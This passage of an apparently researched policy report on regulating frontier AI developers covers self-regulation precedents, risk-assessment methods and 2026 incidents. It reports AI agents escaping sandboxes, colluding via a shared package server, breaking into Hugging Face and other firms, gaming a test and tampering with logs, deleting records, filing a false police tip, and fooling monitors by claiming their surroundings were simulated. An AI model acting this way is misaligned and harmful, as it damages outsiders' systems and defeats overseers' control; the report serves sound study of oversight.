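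The episode partly supports Amodei, because OpenAI promised to match a demanding practice that no law required. It also supports Mowshowitz, because the practice became weaker as it spread. The market alone probably doesn't explain what OpenAI delivered, since by November the company had signed the accord and faced a lawsuit, and it said that the assessments supported its commitments under the accord.

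### What happened in the chemical and nuclear industries

Older industries show that penalties can affect how well a joint pledge works. The American chemical industry's trade association introduced a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow common codes on safety and the environment. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms using the toxic emissions that plants had to report to the US government, and found that members improved more slowly.

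This doesn't prove that joining made firms worse. Firms with poor records have more to gain from looking responsible, so the programme may have attracted firms that were already slow to improve. But the finding is evidence against relying on a pledge alone. A firm could break the codes and stay in the programme, and the public couldn't easily tell it apart from a firm that followed them.

American nuclear operators did better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff, some from other operators, to inspect and grade every plant. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO reported the grades to a meeting of the operators' chief executives, which embarrassed badly run companies in front of their peers.

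Besides embarrassment, operators risked having a plant closed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency. In 1987 it closed Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for change, and senior executives left. INPO's inspectors knew the plants well, and operators had reason to listen to them because the regulator could act if they didn't.

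Like the nuclear operators, AI companies have an interest in each other's safety, because an accident at any leading developer could bring sweeping regulation for all of them, as Anthropic warns in its prospectus. But American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies in the 1980s, so an operator could help a neighbour run its reactor without losing customers. An AI company that opens its training systems to a competitor's staff could lose its lead.

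Measurement is also harder in AI than in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could compare chemical firms because the law required every large plant to report its emissions. Nobody publishes a comparable count of how often each company's AI agents act outside the limits set for them. A company that looked for such cases and disclosed them would appear worse than one that never looked.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about sanctions in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study of seven American security regimes, including ones for nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that such regimes worked less well when any of four elements was weak: a capable lead body, clear requirements, verification and enforcement. The accord of 2026 has some verification, through evaluators that companies choose, but its requirements are general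 and it has no lead body or enforcement.

### Four options for government

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to strengthen security at AI developers and rate their likely effects.

| Option | How it works | Security | Compliance | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | Congress creates a regulator that inspects companies and can suspend their operations | High | High | Heavy |
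| Conditions for federal contracts | Developers must meet security standards before agencies can use their models | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium sets standards, requires outside audits and can withdraw a certificate | Medium to low | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Agencies share intelligence, standards and expertise | Low | Low | Light |

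The ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on case studies and interviews, of designs that nobody has yet tried on AI companies. The accord is near the bottom of the table, but its signatories could move it up a row by creating a certificate that a company could lose.

Federal contracts that required the control would change a firm's revenue. In the two-firm example, a firm would adopt the control if that were the only way to get government business worth more than $70m a year in profit. But a developer with few government customers could ignore the conditions, and an agency that needed the best model might be tempted to waive them.

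A mandatory standard gives a firm a financial reason to comply if the firm expects to lose more than $70m a year by breaking it. If the regulator catches half of the offenders, the fine has to exceed $140m. California's maximum of $1m per violation is far below that. The power to suspend a product would have much more effect. Withdrawing a model that earns $10bn a year costs about $27m a day in revenue, so a three-day suspension would outweigh the gain from breaking the standard.

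### Amodei's five principles

Amodei now supports creating some of that power. In June 2025 he called for a federal transparency standard, arguing that companies might become less willing to disclose their safety work as models grew more powerful (reported in CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). His November 2026 essay goes much further. The table is based on the Japanese summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

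| Principle | What the law would require of companies at or near the frontier |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Checks by the government or by testers it has approved, with power to block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access close to an employee's for independent evaluators |
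| A speed limit | A wait of about 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to build its successor, which an agency could extend |
| Pacing | Safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability, with power to stop a company that doesn't meet them |

The measures in the first four rows would cover internal deployment, which most existing rules treat lightly. Unlike Anthropic's own 14-day rule, they would also make all American companies wait, so no company would give its American rivals an advantage by waiting.

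Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he wants companies that fail to take reasonable care to remain liable even if they have obeyed the rules. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, an October 2025 proposal from a newsletter writer who had worked in government, would instead bar several kinds of state AI law for three years. It would leave redress to the ordinary courts and require developers to disclose their safety practices.

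The best argument for this restraint is that legislators don't yet know which rules would work, while courts can respond to harms as they arise. But courts award compensation only after the damage, and Amodei and Mowshowitz both reply that liability is necessary but can't ensure safety alone.

Some critics find Amodei's plan too weak. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI thinks it would still let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models one at a time is bound to fail because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. Official approval could therefore give false comfort. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence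 and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

Amodei answers that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz says the essay does not explain the belief about safety, or Amodei's confidence that Anthropic would notice if it were wrong. He also warns that a careless company could satisfy the law with a risk assessment that revealed very little.

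Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing a strong bill based on the essay and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

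OpenAI has also put forward legislative proposals. Common Dreams describes Amodei's proposals as more detailed and more explicit about the limits they would impose than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

### Whether such rules protect large companies

Sacks raised a different objection in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic on social media of pursuing regulatory capture and harming start-ups. Regulatory capture means that companies bend rules, or the officials who apply them, to their own advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a related criticism of Amodei's latest essay. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Le Pogam argues that only the largest developers can afford large legal teams, so they will write the rules and keep smaller competitors out. He adds that Amodei's plan has no safeguard against a bad regulator.

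Anthropic's best reply is that small companies would be exempt. The framework it published in June 2026 covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn more than $500m a year from AI or spend more than $1bn a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A start-up that builds a product on another company's model would have no new duties.

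The exemption addresses only part of the objection. If compliance cost $50m a year whatever a company's size, a developer that had just passed $500m in revenue would pay 10% of it, while one with $50bn would pay 0.1%. The burden would therefore be most likely to hurt challengers about to reach the frontier, the competitors an established developer has most reason to fear. Legislators could reduce the problem by phasing in the duties or by funding inspections through a levy on revenue. They could hardly exempt the challengers altogether, because an accident at a smaller developer can do as much damage as one at Anthropic.

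### Antitrust law and foreign competitors

Companies could also relieve some of the competitive pressure by agreeing on controls among themselves, but they are wary of antitrust law. Felstead lists forms of cooperation that range from sharing incident reports to pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Sharing reports of escaped agents carries fairly little legal risk if the reports reveal nothing about prices or product plans. A joint pause looks much more like an agreement to restrict output, which carries serious antitrust risk.

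He proposes legislation modelled on existing exemptions for information-sharing and joint research, together with guidance from regulators. Anthropic asked for such guidance in 2024. An exemption for safety could protect a cartel. A legal waiting period avoids this risk because the government sets its length and the companies don't have to agree on anything.

American law can't bind a developer in China, however, and Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. The Trump administration argues that regulation would invite China to overtake the United States. Whether a 60- to 90-day speed limit would let China overtake depends on how much each new model accelerates research. If a company trained four such models a year and each made research 10% faster, the wait would set it back about 22 to 33 days of progress a year. A six-month lead would then last more than five years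 if nothing else changed. If each model doubled the speed of research, the wait would set the company back 120 to 180 days a year, and the lead would be gone in about 12 to 18 months.

The speed limit would therefore have the greatest downside when it was most needed. Amodei wants to protect the lead by tightening export controls on advanced chips, and he wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China. When President Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed only to have their experts begin talks.

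The argument that regulation would shrink the United States' lead over China is much weaker for rules that hardly slow a company down. A law requiring developers to check that a test environment is sealed, or to notify the owner of any outside server their agent has entered, would barely reduce that lead.

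## What a careful risk assessment would require

Mowshowitz warned that a careless company could satisfy Amodei's proposed law with a risk assessment that revealed very little. A voluntary assessment can reveal just as little. Engineers in older hazardous industries make this less likely by following a set procedure. They list the possible harmful events, estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do, and work out how much of that harm their controls prevent. They then compare the harm they still expect, called the residual risk, with a limit they chose beforehand. If it is too high, they add controls or stop. They repeat the procedure whenever the system or its use changes.

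### Naming and counting the harmful events

A risk assessment has to define events specifically enough to count them. "Loss of control" is too vague, but "the agent runs a command on a server whose owner hasn't agreed" would do. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a useful starting point because it separates harm caused by hostile text that an agent reads, by models that someone has tampered with, and by agents that misbehave without any attacker. An assessor who considered only attackers would miss cases like the university's server.

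Failed attempts should count too. Mowshowitz argues in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that a company should record an incident as soon as a model tries to do something harmful, even if a control stops it. This gives the assessor much more data. If a sandbox stops 98 of 100 escape attempts, a company that counts only escapes has two cases to study instead of 100.

Severity means the harm to everyone affected. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by the co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. In the two-firm example, a firm without the control has an expected loss of $40m a year from accidents, while society's expected loss is $400m. A company that used the $40m figure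 in its risk assessment would be measuring only the risk to itself.

### Giving credit only for tested controls

An assessor needs evidence that a control works, not just a description of what it is supposed to do. Anthropic tested some of its controls by replaying three of its incidents through monitors that had not been running at the time. It reports that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But the company doesn't use those classifiers in cybersecurity evaluations, because they flag too much legitimate work there, so an assessor can't count them as protection during those evaluations.

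Stopping three incidents out of three is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable, because a monitor that stops only 37% of incidents has a 5% chance of doing the same. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor stops at least 90% of incidents, a company would need 29 successes in 29 independent tests. The tests should also use cases the company didn't know about when it built the monitor. Anthropic's newer blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in its incidents, but the company built them after those incidents.

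OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face break-in through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The network fault in September was a more realistic test because nobody had planned it. The result was encouraging, though it is only one case. The monitor flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

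The assessor should also account for what staff do with the alerts. In the earlier monitoring example, reviewers dismissed three of the nine true alarms, so the assessor should credit the monitor with stopping six of the ten harmful actions.

### Choosing the limit first

A team that wants to launch a model can call almost any result acceptable if it chooses the limit after seeing the result. British safety regulators publish rough limits for hazardous sites. They treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as about the most that a site may impose on a member of the public, and a 1 in a million chance as low enough to need little further work.

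Between these two figures, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, a British court explained that this means an operator may refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A precaution that costs slightly more than it saves is therefore still compulsory. The law doesn't fix a ratio, but suppose "grossly" means three times.

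The control in the two-firm example prevents $300m of expected harm a year and costs $100m for a firm that adopts it alone. Under this rule, the firm could refuse only if the control cost more than $900m. It would have to adopt the control whatever its rival did, although doing so would cost it $70m a year.

AI companies have published some harm thresholds of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This sets a level of severity in advance, but a risk limit must also specify how often harm of that severity may occur. OpenAI notes that its safeguards also cover many lesser harms. These need separate limits, because an agent could break into a stranger's server every week without coming close to causing severe harm under this definition.

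### A worked example

Anthropic's search of its cybersecurity evaluations provides real counts. The company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August it found a fourth, in a set of transcripts that the scan had missed. That set is not part of the 141,000, so dividing four by 141,000, to get 28 incidents per million runs, would leave out the runs that the fourth incident came from.

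Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of about 21 per million. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be higher. If it were 55 per million, a scan of this size would find three or fewer incidents only 5% of the time, so 55 is the one-sided 95% upper bound. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same target. Counting runs instead of incidents gives six, or 43 per million, with an upper bound of 84. That bound is too precise, though, because it assumes the runs are independent, and four runs of the same faulty test hardly are.

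The choice of runs matters even more. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is about 0.008 incidents per million transcripts, roughly 2,500 times lower than the first rate. A company could therefore get a more reassuring number by choosing the larger set of transcripts.

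Neither figure applies directly to an agent that compares suppliers' prices online, for example. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, and the runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Results also varied by model. In a simulated version of the exercise, Claude Sonnet 5 took a severely harmful action in 12% of runs and Claude Mythos 5 in 82%. An assessor should look for runs that resemble the planned ones in task, length, model and access, and should give a wide range for the risk estimate if there are few such runs.

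Suppose, however, that a company plans a million runs a year that really are like the 141,000. It sets its limit at one break-in every four years, or 0.25 a year. It has two controls, a network gateway and a live monitor, and tests suggest that each misses 10% of attempts. If the misses are independent, 1% of attempts (10% × 10%) get past both controls. The company would then expect 0.21 break-ins a year, just under its limit.

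Now suppose that one tenth of each control's failures have a shared cause. Perhaps both controls read the same list of permitted targets, and somebody enters a wrong address. The shared fault defeats both controls in 1% of cases. Each control fails for its own reasons in another 9%, and these failures coincide in 9% × 9% = 0.81% of cases. Both controls therefore fail in 1.81% of cases, which leaves 0.39 break-ins a year and puts the company over its limit, although each control performs as well as before.

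| Controls | Cases in which all fail | Break-ins a year at 21 per million | Break-ins a year at 55 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 21 | 55 |
| One | 10% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| Two, independent | 1% | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Two, with a shared cause | 1.81% | 0.39 | 1.0 |
| Three, all with the same shared cause | 1.07% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Two, after removing the shared cause | 0.81% | 0.17 | 0.45 |
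| Three, after removing the shared cause | 0.07% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

A company that used the upper bound would pass only with three controls and no shared cause. It could also cut the number of runs. With two controls and no shared cause, halving the runs would reduce the higher estimate to 0.22 a year.

### Controls that fail together

Engineers call this kind of shared fault a common-cause failure, and the table shows why it matters. Removing the fault helps more than adding a third control that the same fault can defeat. However many such controls a company added, the joint failure rate would not fall below 1%.

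Some of Anthropic's monitors read transcripts after a run, including the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's replays showed that these monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated and the monitors accepted that claim. The same bad argument would have caused both the model's own restraint and the monitoring meant to back it up to fail, so multiplying their separate miss rates would have badly understated the risk.

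Controls can share many other causes of failure. The monitor may be a version of the model it watches. One engineer may configure both the sandbox and the gateway, or every alert may go to the same person, who may be asleep. For each pair of controls, the assessor should identify what single fault would defeat both, then cause it in a safe environment and see what happens. A detector that looks only at network traffic is valuable even if it is less accurate than one that reads the model's reasoning, because a persuasive argument can't affect it.

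### When to assess again

A rate measured on one model may be badly wrong for the next. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Claude Opus 4.6, an early 2026 model, took severely harmful actions in 21% of runs. The rate was four times as high for the later Mythos 5, then fell to 33% for Mythos 5.1. An assessment based on Opus 4.6 would have been out of date as soon as Mythos 5 replaced that model.

A careful risk assessment would give new uses of a model as much weight as new models. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release. Once employees can use a model, they can give it more access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its code, IT之家 reports. The company's failures with its long-running model in July came from this kind of change. OpenAI created new tests based on those failures before it restored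 limited access.

A company also needs to know when a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. According to InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, OpenAI has proposed shared capability thresholds. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crosses each one. The proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A better score could reasonably trigger a new assessment, but a company should also do one when the agent gets new tools, even if the score hasn't changed.

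A company can pause some of its work without stopping all of it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused the workloads in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet through tools, then assessed each one before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Safety cases

The calculation needs a supporting argument that the chosen runs are comparable, the tests are realistic and the list of harmful events is complete. A safety case is that argument in writing, with the evidence attached. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to a given context, so one for an agent in a sealed sandbox wouldn't cover the same agent on the open internet. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system doesn't pose unacceptable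 risk, so a safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk.

A safety case starts with one main claim, such as "this agent will break into an outsider's server less than once in four years". The author divides it into smaller claims until each one is narrow enough to support with a test, a record or a calculation. A developer can argue that the model can't cause the harm, that controls would prevent it, or that the model wouldn't try. As models become more capable, the first argument stops working and the developer has to rely on the other two, which are harder to prove.

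Apollo Research's work at OpenAI shows what the smaller claims can look like. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their controls, whether demanding tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. A checklist would treat these questions separately, whereas an argument lets the reader see how the answers depend on one another. For example, if the reasoning isn't detectable, a record with no known attempts is much weaker evidence that there were none.

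A company may hire clever people to argue for a conclusion it has already reached. A British inquiry into the 2006 loss of a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 people, found that the safety case had missed the danger partly because the people involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case is much more useful if someone motivated to find flaws in it has read it.

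### Standards an assessor could use now

The most widely used security scale for model weights is RAND's five-level scale from 2024, which Google's framework refers to.

| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services |
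| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A company should choose a security level based on how valuable and dangerous the model is, then test whether it has reached that level. In the strictest option that Mitch and colleagues describe, the government would run its own penetration tests, which would give much better evidence than the company's description of its security. However, the scale only covers theft, so a company could reach level 5 and still let its own agent damage a stranger's server.

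The safety and security chapter of the European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is closer to the whole procedure. Developers who sign it promise to identify and analyse each of the large-scale risks of their most capable models, including cyberattacks and loss of control. They must define beforehand what risk they will accept, and go ahead only if the risk they find is within that limit. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a convenient way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only this chapter.

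The code is less helpful for agents used inside a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's duties under both the AI Act and California's law, applies its risk process to models released to outsiders. It applies that process to internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

American guidance deals with internal agents more directly. On 16 October 2026, NIST's center for AI standards published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They are mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies tell developers to expect agents to "frequently" find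 and exploit mistakes in their controls. A developer that follows the practices assesses the risk before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and counts near misses as well as incidents.

The practices also cover detection and recovery. Developers can plant canaries, which are decoy files or passwords that raise an alarm when an agent touches something out of bounds. They should also set rules for shutting down an agent when a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. Before restarting the agent, they should check that the monitors, logs, network lists and stop mechanisms all work, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains.

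The TechRadar article criticizes the agencies for not counting an agent's actions as a control incident if an attacker planted the instructions. It also says their list of things to monitor omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. Its author's company sells security products, but both gaps are real problems for an assessor, who has to count harm to an outsider whether or not an attacker caused it.

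OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases, published in September, recommend that several senior leaders review each case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them be able to veto the training run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the leaders responsible for a run should answer for its safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI also recommends pre-mortems, in which staff imagine that a run has gone badly and explain why. This could help prevent the kind of complacency the Nimrod inquiry found.

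Developers should also track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a level at which this blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a model behaved well only when it noticed a test, every measured rate of misbehaviour would be too low. Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines are a good list, but he doubts that following all of them would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries in particular about relying on a list of known risks, which may leave out the one that matters.

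Both the American practices and OpenAI's guidelines let a company's leaders decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could follow either one faithfully and still accept far more risk to the public than the public would.

### A minimum for internal agents with internet access

A company should first decide whether its agent needs live internet access, and use saved copies of web pages or software if those would be enough. OpenAI has concluded that responsible frontier training should have no live internet access. If the agent does need a connection, the standards and the worked example together suggest eight minimum controls.

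1. A written scope that names the task, the permitted sites and the permitted actions, with a risk assessment that someone outside the team can veto.
2. A monitored gateway that carries all traffic and blocks destinations that are not on the list.
3. Temporary credentials, kept outside the sandbox, with no access to model weights.
4. A person's approval before the agent creates an account, submits a form, publishes a file or changes anything else on an outsider's system.
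5. A live monitor that can block actions, and at least one detector that doesn't rely on the agent's own reasoning.
6. A stop mechanism outside the agent's code, which also acts when the monitor fails or nobody answers a serious alert.
7. Records that the agent can't alter, and a named person who must find and notify any outsider the agent has affected.
8. A test of all these controls before the first run and after every change to the model, its tools or its network.

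The approval rule covers only actions that change other people's systems, so it shouldn't produce the 300 requests an hour that make approval meaningless. A research agent that mostly reads would rarely need approval. Developers whose agents constantly fill in forms would have to approve whole categories of action in advance, and they should test those categories especially carefully.

A company that leaves out any of these controls because of competition should be able to name the control and estimate roughly how much business it would have lost by adopting it.

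### Objections and answers

The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of behaviour that has never happened. By the same 95% standard, a new agent with no incidents in 1,000 runs could still have a true rate of 3,000 per million. Simulations help less than they seem to. Anthropic warns that its simulated rates are probably too high, because the software that ran the exercises was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Its models were also right when they concluded that their surroundings were fake.

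An assessor can often make a decision without knowing the exact rate. In the worked example, two controls that can fail from a shared cause meet the limit only if the underlying rate is below about 14 per million. The evidence clearly doesn't establish that the rate is that low, so the company needs more protection whether the true rate is 21 or 55 per million. The assessor can be even more confident when comparing controls, because removing the shared cause works better than adding a third control at any underlying rate. When even a rough range would be a guess, the assessor should say so and limit what the agent can reach until there is more experience with it.

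Critics can also rightly say that the limit is a value judgement. Mowshowitz quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that developers should train agents only if they can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. Mowshowitz would accept some interference if the company paid for the damage and the amount were well within what it could pay. No calculation can settle this disagreement, but the assessor can publish the limit, show whether the result would also pass a stricter one, and set a separate limit for people who get nothing from the agent. Someone other than the team that wants to launch the agent should choose the limit. A company that runs an agent without stating a limit is also making a value judgement, but nobody else can examine it.

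The last objection is that delay does harm, because customers wait longer for something useful and safety researchers may lose access to the models they study. The assessor should count these losses against delay when applying the rule about gross disproportion. Some of them are avoidable. During its summer pause, OpenAI gave priority to moving safety work into secured environments and continued with smaller training runs.

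Business that goes to a rival is a loss to the firm but mostly a gain to someone else, so it matters to the public's calculation only if the rival is more dangerous. In the two-firm example, society gains $275m a year when one firm adopts the control and the other does not. The customers who leave might make an accident at the rival more likely, but the rival's yearly chance of a $10bn accident would have to rise from 4% to above 6.75% for the control to do more harm than good. A company that refuses a control because a careless rival would benefit should have to show that the extra danger is that large.

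## How the voluntary controls compared with that standard in the 2026 incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the fullest accounts of agents reaching other people's systems in 2026. In their incidents, several of the eight minimum controls were missing or failed. OpenAI's monitoring raised alarms, but staff let the work continue. At Anthropic, nobody was watching the runs as they happened.

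### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In early summer, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes the controls on the test. Each agent ran in its own isolated container, and network controls restricted outbound traffic. An internal server supplied software packages so that agents didn't have to download them from the internet. A cybersecurity tool monitored the research network. OpenAI had switched off the filters its products use against dangerous cyber requests.

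The package server connected sandboxes that were supposed to be separate. Agents shared a login to it, and from 12 May some of them used it to leave each other messages. OpenAI had several chances to notice this.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access |
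| 27 June | Probed the research network | An alert went off, and on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it didn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they already controlled | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the server down and closed the routes they knew about |
| 7–9 July | Found another way to the internet | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
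| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | None |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A new alert led staff to connect the agents with Hugging Face, and OpenAI informed the company and stopped the tests |

Under the standard in the previous section, an agent's escape from its sandbox is an incident even if it harms no outsider. OpenAI should therefore have reassessed the test after 26 May, almost eight weeks before the test stopped. The staff who investigated on 27 June saw that agents were using the package server to exchange messages and move through the network. But on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

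The layers of protection also depended on each other. On 9 July, an agent broke out of its sandbox and took full control of the virtual machine around it. The network controls initially stopped it from reaching the internet, but it got around them through the package server, which needed outside access to function. This was a common-cause failure, because the same weak service let the agents both contact each other and get out.

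OpenAI already had safeguards that might have helped. In a test it created after the incident, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual harness and instructions. The automatic review system from OpenAI's products, applied to some of the July runs, would have flagged many dangerous actions. OpenAI had a good reason to remove filters that change a model's answers during a capability test, but that reason doesn't apply to a reviewer that only alerts a person, since such a reviewer doesn't affect the model's score.

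Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they developed a general method of cheating on the test, and they later tried to tamper with logs to make the scorer accept it. Logs that agents can alter would fail the standard's requirement for reliable records.

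OpenAI asked the investigators to cover only those seven days, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. The missed warnings came earlier, so the evidence about them comes from OpenAI. The company deserves some credit for publishing it, but outsiders can't tell whether staff resumed the tests on 7 July because they were in a hurry or because they thought they had fixed the problem.

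METR has since said that, for a thorough investigation, investigators should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR also suggests that a narrower investigation could come first, so that the public gets the basic facts quickly.

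### Anthropic's four evaluation incidents

Anthropic started searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure. It stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in test environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target and was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

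In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one. Each time, it recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real systems, and then entered a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets, broke into another company, and stopped when it realised the target was real.

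In the fourth incident, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic found the overlooked transcripts in August while collecting material for METR's outside investigation, before METR had reported any findings.

These tests fell short of the minimum controls because they lacked a verified network boundary, a written scope and a live monitor. Anthropic admits that it and Irregular could also have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards. The agents may have gone further because they couldn't finish the exercise as intended. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, and the research model couldn't reach its target at all.

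Anthropic did have one barrier in place, as the tests ran on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. Its own assets were therefore better protected than third parties' servers, as self-interest would predict, although separating tests from company systems is also ordinary good practice. The OpenAI case fits that prediction less well, because the missing controls exposed the company too. Its agents gained administrator access to part of its own research infrastructure.

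Anthropic's first description of the incidents was milder than its later one. In July it called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and wrote that Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased and reckless way, and that it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. In its July account of Opus 4.7, Anthropic mentioned stolen credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows. In the later summary, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

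METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff, but it does not appear to have published its findings by early December. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is separate from that investigation. In October METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe this review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it redacted nothing.

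### The false police tip

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a Philadelphia police website a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic had told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. But the instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

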